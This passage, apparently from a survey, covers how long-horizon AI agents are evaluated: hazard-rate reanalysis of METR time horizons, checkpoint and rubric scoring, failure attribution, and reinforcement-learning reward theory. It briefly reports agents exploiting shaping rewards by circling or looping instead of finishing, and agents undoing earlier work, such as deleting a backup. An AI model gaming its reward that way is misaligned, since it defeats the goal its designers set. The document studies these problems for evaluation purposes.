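The result for the second release depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao separated timed tasks from estimated ones, no leading model's interval clearly indicated a rising hazard in either group. This may be partly because smaller samples give wider intervals. But the median shift also rose from 0.66 for all tasks to 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated ones, where 1 means a constant hazard. The estimated group covers fewer models. Combining the two kinds of task may have made the hazard seem to rise, though Zhao could not establish the cause.

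The two releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. Merlet Echavarría (2026), another preprint described by Zhao, used four runs instead of two. It found that the 50% horizon for succeeding on all four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding on a single run. With a constant hazard it would be four times shorter, so this result also points to a rising hazard, but it comes from the same data.

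Zhao's conclusions rest on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

- Separate runs of a task are independent. If runs launched together suffered the same fault in the test environment, they would agree more often and the hazard would falsely appear to rise. Zhao's comparison of runs from different batches, started at least an hour apart, guards against this, but not against faults that last longer.
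- The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to repeat and which runs to exclude did not distort the sample. For example, repeating hard tasks more often when they are long could shift the estimate.
- The overall success rates follow METR's log-logistic curve.
- A longer task behaves like a shorter one that continues. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and without it $k$ says nothing about what happens during a run.

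The second assumption looks especially doubtful. Suppose that an agent always completes a task if it has the necessary skills and always fails otherwise, and that longer tasks more often need a skill it lacks. Repeated runs of a task would then always have the same outcome, and Zhao's method would give a steeply rising hazard even if the risk of failure didn't rise during any run. The first release gives some reason to suspect this. Its estimates for the leading models correspond to a $k$ of about 2.3 to 4.1. With $k = 3$, an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time would complete a half-hour version 92% of the time and a two-hour version 0.4% of the time. That resembles a limit on ability more than a gradual accumulation of errors. Zhao accepts that the data would also fit if the difficulty of a task grew faster than the time it takes a human.

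The finding doesn't require the hazard to follow a Weibull curve. Zhao proves that if the average hazard never increases with length, the shift must be at least one at every length. An interval below one is therefore evidence against both a constant and a falling hazard. This inference still depends on the other assumptions, and it doesn't imply that the hazard rises everywhere.

The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, and that he checked the proofs and results himself. Readers can verify the two-line central identity by hand, as in the example with two half-lives. The reanalysis is harder to check, although the code is public. It tests many combinations of model and method without correcting for the number of tests, so a few individual intervals may be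 misleading.

### An experiment that could decide

Zhao proposes measuring the same task at several lengths. An evaluator might take a software project that needs 100 minutes of human work, cut it after 25, 50 and 75 minutes of that work, and test the result at each cut. Many separate runs at each length would show how the success rate changes with length on that one task, without the effect of mixing different tasks.

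If the agent completes the whole project half the time, its success rate on the first 50 minutes should be about 63% with a falling hazard ($k = 0.6$), 71% with a constant hazard and 84% with a rising hazard ($k = 2$). With 100 runs at each length, an evaluator would detect the rising hazard more often than not. Distinguishing the falling hazard from a constant one would take several hundred runs at each length, and METR's original study used about eight.

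Planting errors in some runs would help explain any change in the hazard. An evaluator could alter a value in the agent's files 50 minutes into a random half of the runs, much as Serval altered a model's count. If the agent usually finds and fixes the error, the altered runs should succeed almost as often as the others. If the altered runs fail more often, the evaluator can check whether the agent only carried the wrong value forward or also made new mistakes in work that didn't depend on it.

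The design needs tasks whose early stages an evaluator can test separately. Many tasks lack such stages because an agent can reasonably do the work in a different order or leave a part unfinished until the end. An agent that knows it must deliver only the first half may also work differently from one that must then build on that half, so the shortened task might not carry the same risk as the first half of the full task.

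## What do checkpoints, rubrics and failure labels add to a pass-or-fail score?

Zhao's proposed experiment would cut a task short and test the work done up to that point. Many benchmarks already use an easier method, letting the agent attempt the whole task and then awarding credit for each intermediate result it reached or requirement it met. Some evaluators also read the failed runs and label what went wrong and where.

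Checkpoints, rubrics and failure labels all give more information than a pass-or-fail score. But a partial score from checkpoints or rubrics can rise for reasons that have little to do with finishing the task, and people who label failures often disagree about where a run went wrong.

### When every run fails

A pass-or-fail score can't rank agents that never pass. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and that Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. If AISI counted only finished attacks, an agent that always stopped after step 31 would score the same as one that always stopped after step 1.

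The problem also affects agents that pass occasionally. An agent with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and an agent with a 2% success rate has an 82% chance. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence of which agent was tested, but the number of steps completed might distinguish the two.

But an average number of steps doesn't tell us how close an agent is to finishing. Suppose that every step carries the same risk and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

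$$p + p^2 + \cdots + p^{32},$$

where $p$ is the step accuracy. An average of 16 requires $p \approx 0.953$, and an agent with that accuracy would finish about 22% of its attempts. Another agent might complete the first 16 steps every time and then meet one that it cannot do. It has the same average and never finishes. To tell these agents apart, an evaluator has to report where each attempt stopped.

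### How evaluators build partial scores

*TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks in a simulated software company, divides each task into checkpoints worth a stated number of points. Its partial score is

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{total points}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}},$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent completed the whole task and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three points out of four scores $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0 = 0.375$. With the fourth point it scores 1. The last point to be earned is therefore worth 0.625, five times as much as each of the others, because the designers wanted to reward finishing.

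An average of such scores is hard to interpret. An agent that earns three points out of four on every task averages 0.375, as does one that completes three tasks in eight and earns nothing on the rest. The second agent is the better choice for work where an unfinished task is useless, so anyone choosing an agent for such work also needs the completion rate.

A rubric is a list of requirements that a grader checks separately, and they need not come in a fixed order. In the revenue example, the requirements might be to use the current price list, price every order, add up the orders by region, check the regional figures against the grand total, and write the file. The agent used the wrong price list but met the other four requirements, so a grader who considered each one separately could give it 4/5 for a useless file.

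*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, lets the designer make one item a prerequisite for another. If the prerequisite fails, every item that depends on it also counts as failed. When the price list is a prerequisite for the other four items, the same run scores 0/5. Fan and colleagues similarly count work built on an error as wrong, but in *WebArena-Pro* the designer decides in advance which items depend on which.

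*Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, sets the score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. In its single-turn tasks, the agent must make the correct main decision and complete the required actions, which together account for 50% to 60% of the score. Without such a rule, an agent that approved a payment it should have refused might still earn nearly half the points for a well-written explanation. The rule leaves less room for partial credit. In one of the benchmark's two settings, a Gemini model passed 77 of 200 attempts in full and had a mean score of 0.513, so its other 123 attempts averaged about 0.21.

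Evaluators can also compare a run with a reference path, such as an expert's recorded actions or the shortest known solution. In robot navigation, for instance, researchers give a successful run less credit the longer its route is relative to the shortest one. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the rubric score by the number of steps, because its tasks are on the live web and nobody knows the shortest solution.

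### Rubrics on long web tasks

Odysseys has 200 tasks, most based on the browsing histories of paid volunteers. In one, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York, confirm from each surgeon's profile page that they do the right operations, leave all ten pages open, and enter the details in a spreadsheet. The tasks have about six rubric items each, 1,225 in total. A language model judges each item in a separate call, using the full record of actions and screenshots. Jang and colleagues report the average share of items passed and the share of "perfect" tasks, in which the agent passed every item.

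| Model | Average rubric score | Perfect tasks | Average steps | Rubric score per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% | 80.4 | 0.79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.4% | 10.5% | 41.7 | 1.12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.5% | 6.5% | 86.1 | 0.42% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.0% | 1.0% | 76.6 | 0.23% |

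The average rubric score can separate weak models that a pass-or-fail score rates the same, as its supporters claim. Neither of the last two models completed any of the 109 hard tasks, yet their average scores are far apart. Among stronger models, the average can make large differences in task completion look small. Sonnet 4.6 scores about 1.3 times as high as GPT-5.4 mini on average but completes three times as many tasks.

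The score per step is harder to defend. It ranks GPT-5.4 mini above Opus 4.6, which completes over four times as many tasks, because a short run can score high per step even with modest results. It also depends on what counts as a step. Here a step is one call to the model, and GPT-5.4 issues about two actions per call while Opus always issues one.

To check the rubric judge, people rated each rubric item for 120 of Opus's runs. The judge's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.79 for single items and 0.85 for whether a task was perfect. For a model that gave one verdict on the whole run, it was 0.51. This comparison favours the rubric judge because the people were also filling in the rubric. A judge of the whole run might disagree with them because it made mistakes or because it considered something the rubric left out.

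The item scores also show why an evaluator can't calculate a judge's reliability on whole runs from its reliability on single items. The judge accepted 96% of the items that people accepted. If it missed the rest at random, it would accept all six items of a typical successful run only 78% of the time. It accepted 97% of the runs that people had passed in full, so most of its wrong rejections must have been in runs that failed on other items.

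### The effect of a larger step budget

The results in the table come from runs limited to 100 steps, and Opus 4.6 reached that limit on 39% of tasks. When Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps, the share of tasks it completed perfectly rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. (An appendix gives the first figure as 86 of 200 tasks, or 43%, but the results by difficulty add up to 89, or 44.5%.) The increase is 64 tasks, more than half of the 111 that Opus had not completed perfectly within 100 steps.

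More steps did not help every model. On 76 hard tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B completed one by step 100 and no more by step 200, while Opus's completion rate rose from about 10% to 65%. Only about a tenth of Qwen's runs reached the 200-step limit, so most ended for some other reason.

Partial credit at a cut-off can therefore mean that the agent is still making progress or that it is stuck. For Opus it mostly meant unfinished work, since its partly successful runs averaged 97 of the 100 steps allowed. Recording whether the agent stopped by itself gives an evaluator some idea of which is true, but only a longer run can confirm it. The limit also doesn't explain every failure, because Opus would have completed only 86% of the tasks even if every run that reached 200 steps had gone on to succeed.

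### Where partial credit misleads

Comparing an agent with a reference path penalises it for finding another way to do the task. In Odysseys, when websites blocked Opus, it sometimes retrieved archived copies of their pages. When product pages failed to display properly, GPT-5.4 read details such as stock and sizes from the source code, which it did in 23 runs. In the task about knee surgeons, GPT-5.4 encoded the whole table as text inside a short program and pasted it into the spreadsheet at once. That run passed every item, but a grader who compared its actions with those of a person filling in cells one by one would have found little overlap.

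Rubrics avoid this problem if their items describe results instead of actions, but each item is still a pass-or-fail test. One task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, and one rubric item requires an itinerary with a game at every stadium. An agent that finds 29 games gets no more credit for that item than an agent that finds none. Opus and GPT-5.4 often got stuck collecting information on tasks with 10 to 30 venues, and scored zero on all of these tasks. The rubric was meant to distinguish between failed runs, but here it gave no more information than a single pass-or-fail score.

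An agent can also earn credit for work it later undoes. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that filters a shop's products to show only new ones but, many pages later, puts a refurbished one in the basket. Another agent deletes a database backup before it has finished transferring the data. Checkpoints for applying the filter and making the backup would give both agents credit.

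Whether this matters depends on when the grader looks. Let $g_i(t)$ be 1 if requirement $i$ holds after step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be the last step. The grader can score the requirement as

$$\max_t g_i(t) \quad \text{or} \quad g_i(T).$$

The first score gives credit if the requirement ever held, and the second only if it holds at the end. The people who checked the Odysseys judge rated whether each item was satisfied during the run, which is closer to the first. Giving credit this way is reasonable for "find the recipe" but not for "leave the tab open". Neither score detects an agent that broke a rule and then restored the original state, such as one that briefly made a private file public. To detect that, the grader needs the minimum of $g_i(t)$ over the run, which gives credit only if the requirement held at every step.

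### Runs that never reach the ability being tested

Evaluators often design a long task to test one ability, such as remembering a fact and using it later. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond End-to-End Success* that a run may fail before the agent gets a chance to use that ability. They built several computer-security tasks in simulated networks. In the main one, the agent has to find a value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value to gain access. One of the ten checkpoints records whether the agent saw the value.

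Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15. Nine of Flash's ten failures provide no evidence about its memory, because it never encountered the value in those runs. It completed five of the six runs in which it did. Without this detail, the gap in completion rates would look like a difference in memory.

The success rate among runs that reach a checkpoint can also be misleading, because those runs may have been easier from the start. An experiment by Shao and colleagues addresses this. In the failed runs they had read, Flash kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring others, so they reran the 8-action version on 92 new versions of the network. In one set of runs, the software sent the agent a hint about which services used which protocol, and in a matching set it sent a message of the same length with no useful information.

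| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, neutral message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Saw the value, with hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Completed the task, neutral message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Completed the task, with hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |

With the hint, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs that saw the value rose by 30 percentage points. After seeing it, the agent nearly always finished, in 86 of 88 runs with the hint and 56 of 57 without it. So the runs that saw the value only because of the hint were not much harder later on, and the memory part of the task was easy for this model.

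The same hint made Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model, less likely to see the value. Across all conditions, it completed only 36% of the runs in which it had seen the value, against 98% for the older model. The researchers did not establish why. The hint's effect on seeing the value is too large to be due to chance, but the newer model's lower completion rate with the hint than without it could be.

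These results are a problem for any score that adds up checkpoints. With the neutral message, the newer model would rank far ahead of the older one if scored on seeing the value, but behind it if scored on finishing. A checkpoint that almost guarantees success for one model may be a weak sign of success for another, so no fixed number of points can represent how much closer it brings an agent to finishing.

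Two of the other tasks show how a success rate can be misread. In one, Shao and colleagues wanted to compare how agents respond when a method gives an unclear result twice. No agent tried the method a second time in any of the 20 runs, so they couldn't make the comparison. The agents still completed 18 of the runs, but this 90% success rate doesn't measure how they respond to repeated unclear results. In the other task, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed four of five runs of the short version but only two of five runs of the long one. The long version also required an extra search, which the agent never completed in the three failed runs, so the lower score may not mean that it forgot the password it had found early on.

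### What kind of failure was it?

A checkpoint shows how far a run got but not what stopped it, so evaluators also read the log and label the failure. Wang, Bai and colleagues built a test called HORIZON, which lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They ran it on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. A language model then sorted 1,995 failed runs into seven kinds of failure, including planning errors, misread instructions, false assumptions and forgotten constraints.

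Two people labelled the same 40 failed runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.61, while the model and one person agreed with a kappa of 0.84. Both figures measure agreement on the kind of failure, not on the step where it happened. The higher kappa doesn't show that the model labels failures better than people do. Wang and colleagues calibrated the model against human labels, so it may have learned one person's way of applying the categories, and 40 runs is a small sample.

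Planning errors were the most common label for both models tested, at 65% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 47% for Claude Sonnet 4. This is partly due to the test's design. In the robot tasks, where 95% of failures were labelled as planning errors, the model had to write out the whole plan before the arms moved. It never saw the result of an action, so it had few other ways to fail.

Failure counts also depend on the labelling rules. HORIZON has a category for early mistakes that carry forward and spoil later work, but its judge almost never used it, while *LongDS-Bench* found that wrong intermediate results were the largest group of failures specific to long tasks. The two use different tasks, but they also assign causes differently. For its worked examples, HORIZON picks the cause closest to the point where the run went wrong. If a bad plan produces a wrong table and the wrong table ruins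 the report, one evaluator can call this a planning error and another an accumulated error, and both would be correct.

HORIZON's categories can also overlap. An agent may forget a constraint, make a false assumption as a result and then base its plan on that assumption. A chart that assigns each run to a single category hides this overlap, so a developer may work on planning when better memory would have prevented the bad plan.

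### Which step was it?

Finding the step at which a run went wrong is harder than naming the kind of failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents and had people mark the agent responsible and the decisive step. Their best automatic method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find the errors in 148 long logs that people had annotated. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

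Those models are now old, but newer ones still had the problem when they judged a whole log at once. In May 2026, Madvil and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on TRAIL in two ways. In one, it read the whole log and listed the errors. In the other, it judged each span (a single model call or tool call) separately as part of the company's own evaluation system.

| Share of flagged spans that people had also marked | Whole log at once | Span by span |
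|---|---|---|
| Research questions (GAIA) | 29% | 82% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench) | 7% | 86% |

Both methods used the same model, so the difference in results came from the method. Nearly a quarter of the software logs were also too long for the model to read in one go. Reading the whole log was much less of a handicap for naming the kinds of error present than for locating them. On a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, the model scored 0.43 on the research questions when it read the whole log, compared with 0.55 for the span-by-span system.

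The 82% and 86% are less impressive than they look because they cover only the spans that the system flagged and leave out the errors it missed. The logs contain between five and six marked errors on average, and a judge that correctly flagged one of them and nothing else would score 100%. For the same reason, these figures aren't comparable with the 14.2%, which is the success rate for picking out one decisive step. Madvil and colleagues were also testing their own company's product.

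They also found faults in TRAIL's answer key. In one log, an agent called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments several times. The annotators marked the first two errors on the tool call that failed and the next two on the model call that had produced the arguments. Both choices are defensible, since the mistake originates in the model call and shows up in the tool call, but a judge that consistently applied either rule would lose points. *AgentAtlas* encountered the same ambiguity when it gave credit for answers that were off by one step.

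Even with a correct list of errors, we don't know which ones mattered. By default, Madvil and colleagues' system marks a whole run as failed if any span within it fails. They acknowledge that a harmless formatting error can therefore fail a long and otherwise sound run, and they propose weighting errors by severity and effect on the outcome. But an evaluator can't know an error's effect without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

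### Is there always one decisive step?

On a natural definition, a step was decisive if the run would have succeeded with that step done correctly. Some failed runs have no such step. If the agent in the revenue example had used the wrong price list and also assigned several customers to the wrong region, correcting only one mistake would still have left the file wrong.

Other runs have several steps where a different action could have prevented the failure. The agent could have got the file right by opening the current price list, or by noticing the old date when it inspected its output. An annotator can follow a rule of blaming the earliest such step, but the label then partly reflects that rule. The later step may matter more to a developer who wants the agent to catch its own mistakes.

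An agent can fail even when no single action is wrong. In one Odysseys task, Opus spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices for a birthday weekend in New York and reached the 200-step limit without writing the plan it had been asked for. Each price check was reasonable, but there were too many, and any exact point at which the agent should have stopped would be arbitrary.

Chance complicates the definition further, because an agent may act differently each time it continues from the same point. We can replace the yes-or-no question with a probability. Let $V_t$ be the chance that the agent would complete the task if it continued from the state it had reached after step $t$. At the end of a failed run this chance is zero, so the losses at each step add up to the chance it started with:

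$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_{t-1} - V_t) = V_0.$$

Suppose the agent's chance of success, $V_t$, starts at 80%. In one failed run, it might fall to 5% at a single step, and it makes sense to call that step decisive. In another, it might fall by two percentage points at each of 40 steps. An annotator told to name one step could still do so, but that step would account for only a fortieth of the loss. $V_t$ can also fall through no fault of the agent, for example when a website goes down.

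An evaluator could estimate $V_t$ by restarting the agent many times from each point in the run. With 20 restarts after each of 50 steps, diagnosing one failure would take 1,000 attempts. Shao and colleagues' experiment with hints takes less computation because it tests one suspected cause across many runs, but it measures the average effect and doesn't identify the cause of any particular failure. Both methods require the evaluator to restore the environment to an earlier state, which is easy for a simulated network and usually impossible for a live website.

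## Are there goals that no sum of step scores can express?

Checkpoint scores can mislead if an evaluator picks the wrong checkpoints or weights them wrongly. But for some goals, no choice of step scores would always rank runs correctly if each score depends only on the agent's current situation and its next action. Researchers in reinforcement learning have proved this and worked out what would fix the problem.

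### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and tries to make the expected total as large as possible. Later rewards often count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots,$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 1$, this is a plain sum. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising such a total. This is the reward hypothesis. An evaluator who adds up step scores relies on something similar, namely that agents with higher average totals are better at meeting the goal.

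Most of the theory concerns Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. A state is a description of the situation, such as a robot's position on a grid. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study Markov rewards partly because they are standard in the field and partly because rewards that depend on the whole history may be too hard to learn from. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. For example, an agent with ten possible actions at each step can produce $10^{20}$ sequences of 20 actions.

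### Two choices that have to match

Suppose an agent has to write a date in each of two reports. It can put the day first (*a*) or the month first (*b*), but it must use the same format in both, so the acceptable runs are $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the scores for the choices in the first and second reports. Whoever scores the second report doesn't see the first.

We want both acceptable runs to have the highest possible total, $M$:

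$$r_1(a) + r_2(a) = r_1(b) + r_2(b) = M.$$

Neither $(b,a)$ nor $(a,b)$ can score more than $(a,a)$, so $r_1(b) \le r_1(a)$ and $r_2(b) \le r_2(a)$. But the two *b* scores add up to the same total as the two *a* scores, so neither *b* score can be lower than the matching *a* score. The two formats therefore score the same in each report, and the inconsistent runs also total $M$.

Letting the two consistent runs have different totals doesn't help. Together they use the same four scores as the two inconsistent runs, so the two pairs have the same combined total, and the consistent runs can't both score higher than the inconsistent ones. Discounting doesn't help either, because it only multiplies the second score by a constant. Averaging gives the same ranking as adding, and multiplying fails for the same reason as long as no score is negative. Taking the minimum fails too, because the lowest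 of the four scores belongs to one of the consistent runs, and that run can't score higher than any other.

Step scores can still lead an agent to behave acceptably. If the agent earns one point for each *a* and nothing for *b*, its best run is $(a,a)$, which is consistent. That may be enough for a developer who only needs the agent to learn one acceptable way of working. But an evaluator who used the same scores would give one point to each inconsistent run and none to $(b,b)$, even though $(b,b)$ is also consistent.

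### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this example, in which the agent must choose each action exactly once. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. The task can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Every acceptable policy must have the highest expected total, and every other policy a lower one.
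- An ordering of policies. Alice might consider some policies excellent, some adequate and some unacceptable.
- An ordering of runs of a fixed length. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal in under 20.

For each form, they prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever of the four directions that is, when the state is the agent's position. The reward for moving left from a square can't depend on whether the agent also moved left from the previous square.

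A designer can check whether any set of step rewards expresses a particular task. Each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so standard methods can either find suitable rewards or show that none exist. The check is efficient relative to the size of the problem, but it requires a complete description of an environment with a finite number of states.

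Abel and colleagues applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples. But a random set of policies is unlikely to resemble a task that anyone wants done, so the experiment doesn't show how often real evaluations have the problem.

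They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This makes it harder to write one scoring rule for a benchmark with many environments.

### Remembering the first choice

The date problem is easy to fix if the scorer of the second report has access to the format the agent used in the first. The second step then scores one point if the formats match and zero otherwise.

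| First report | Second report | One point for each *a* | One point for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | 2 | 1 |
| *a* | *b* | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | *a* | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | *b* | 0 | 1 |

This is still a sum of step scores, but the state at the second step now includes a record of the first choice. A language-model agent usually has its earlier actions in its context, so it can match the format it used before. Only a scorer who looks at each step in isolation lacks that record.

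The repair works for any goal that an evaluator can state as a score for the whole run. Let $u(h)$ be the score of a run $h$, including an unfinished one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that we can define the reward for a further step $e$ as the change it makes:

$$r(e; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } e) - u(h).$$

When we add these rewards over a run, everything cancels except the final score and the starting one. A sum of step scores can therefore express any such goal if each step score may depend on the entire history. But the step scores may then provide little information beyond the final result. If $u$ is 1 for a finished and correct file and 0 otherwise, every step scores 0 until the last, and the last step's score is the pass-or-fail result for the whole run.

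A more practical approach is for the scorer to remember only what the goal requires. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposes giving the scorer a small memory, a finite-state machine with rules for how the memory changes after each event and what reward the agent receives. For the two reports, three memory states are enough: no date yet, first date in format *a*, and first date in format *b*. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, as well as goals written in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Rewarding Behaviors* gives an algorithm that converts a problem with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent one with Markov rewards.

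Adding memory to the state makes the set of states larger. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a grid where an agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The memory needs five values, for zero to four flags collected. If the agent could collect the flags in any order, the memory would have to record which flags the agent had, and there are 16 possibilities. With 20 flags there are over a million, and each can occur at every position on the grid. The designer also has to know in advance what the memory should record. Few people would think of recording the date format before they had seen an agent mix two formats.

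### When added rewards change the best behaviour

A reward that expresses the goal may still be hard to learn from. An agent rewarded only for finishing gets no feedback if it never finishes. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, a practice called shaping. The term comes from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet and then for going near the slippers.

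Klassen shows how adding points for progress can go wrong, using the example of a bicycle that moves along a line of four positions. Each move loses one point, and going from the last position to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for every move towards the goal. A forward move now earns a net two points and a backward move still loses one, so going forward and back earns one point. Without discounting, the agent can raise its total indefinitely by repeating this loop and never reaching the goal.

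The same thing happened in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded an agent for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

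$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the bicycle example, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move then gains three extra points and a backward move loses three. Going forward and back still loses two points in total, as it did before the designer added the potentials.

The general proof adds up $F$ over a run of $T$ steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so they cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, the new total is

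$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, every policy's total changes by the same amount, because the agent doesn't choose its starting state $s_0$. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses the condition on end states. Without it, an agent might get a higher total by stopping in a state with a high potential than by completing the task.

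Ng and colleagues also proved that any other reward added for moving between states could make a worse policy look best if the designer knows nothing more about the environment. The exception is an added reward equivalent to rescaling the original rewards.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with discounting, an agent can earn added rewards by going round a loop. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the end state has a potential of 0, and every other state has a potential of −10. Each step that doesn't end the run then earns an extra $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ point. An agent that circles forever collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$ points, but an agent that ends the run immediately also collects 10, so circling gives no overall advantage.

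The theorem also means that safe step rewards don't help compare agents, because they give the same ranking by expected total as the original rewards. They can only help an agent learn faster. Checkpoint credit in a benchmark does add information, because an agent that stops halfway keeps its points.

### What a step is worth depends on what follows

Klassen notes that learning would be easy if each state's potential were the highest expected total score the agent could get from there. But a designer who knew those totals would already have solved the problem. In practice, the designer has to estimate how promising each state is, and a state's promise depends on what the agent will do next.

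Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected total from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$, and let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be its expected total if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage of the action is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

If the only reward is one point for completing the task, $V^\pi(s)$ is the agent's chance of success, and the advantage is the average change the action makes to that chance. The course notes *Reward Shaping* show that shaping with a potential doesn't alter the advantage, because it subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from both terms.

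Suppose two agents have to price a list of orders, and each normally does it by hand and succeeds 60% of the time. Writing a script instead would raise the chance of success to 90% for the first agent, which is good at debugging, and lower it to 30% for the second, which is bad at it. The same step in the same situation therefore has an advantage of 30 percentage points for the first agent and −30 for the second. A scorer who had read everything up to that point, which is enough to solve the problem of the date formats, couldn't tell which figure applied without also knowing how the agent would continue.

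### Models that score steps of reasoning

This matters for process reward models, which developers train to score single steps in a solution. They use the scores to choose among several solutions or as rewards in further training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total as

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t}),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $z_{1:t}$ is all the reasoning up to step $t$. Each score can draw on everything written so far, so the proof about date formats doesn't apply. A process reward model can notice that one date contradicts an earlier one, but it can't see the rest of the solution.

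Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of models. Some were trained on direct judgments of each step, like those in PRM800K, a public dataset of labelled steps in mathematical solutions. Others were trained on how often continuations from a step reach the right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes such success rates, which depend on the model that writes the continuations. A wrong step gets a high score if that model usually corrects the error, and a correct step gets a low score if it starts a method that the model can't carry out.

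*Rewarding Progress* (2024) objects to using these success rates directly as rewards, because they mix the quality of a step with the quality of the position before it. A step that lowers the chance of success from 95% to 85% scores 0.85, while one that raises it from 10% to 30% scores 0.30. The paper recommends rewarding the change in the chance of success, called the advantage.

Adding up the chance of success at each step would create the same problem as in the bicycle example. Ten steps at 90% total nine points, and ten more steps that change nothing would add another nine. Rewarding changes in the chance of success avoids this because their total depends only on the starting chance and the final result, as with the step-by-step losses in a failed run.

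Rewarding progress raises two difficulties. The first is choosing a model to write the continuations. A model that succeeds from every position gives every step an advantage of zero, and so does one that never succeeds. *Rewarding Progress* argues that the best choice is usually different from the model in training. The second difficulty is noise. With 16 continuations from each position and a true success rate near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of about 12.5 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 18 points, so a step that improves the chance of success by five points would be very hard to detect.

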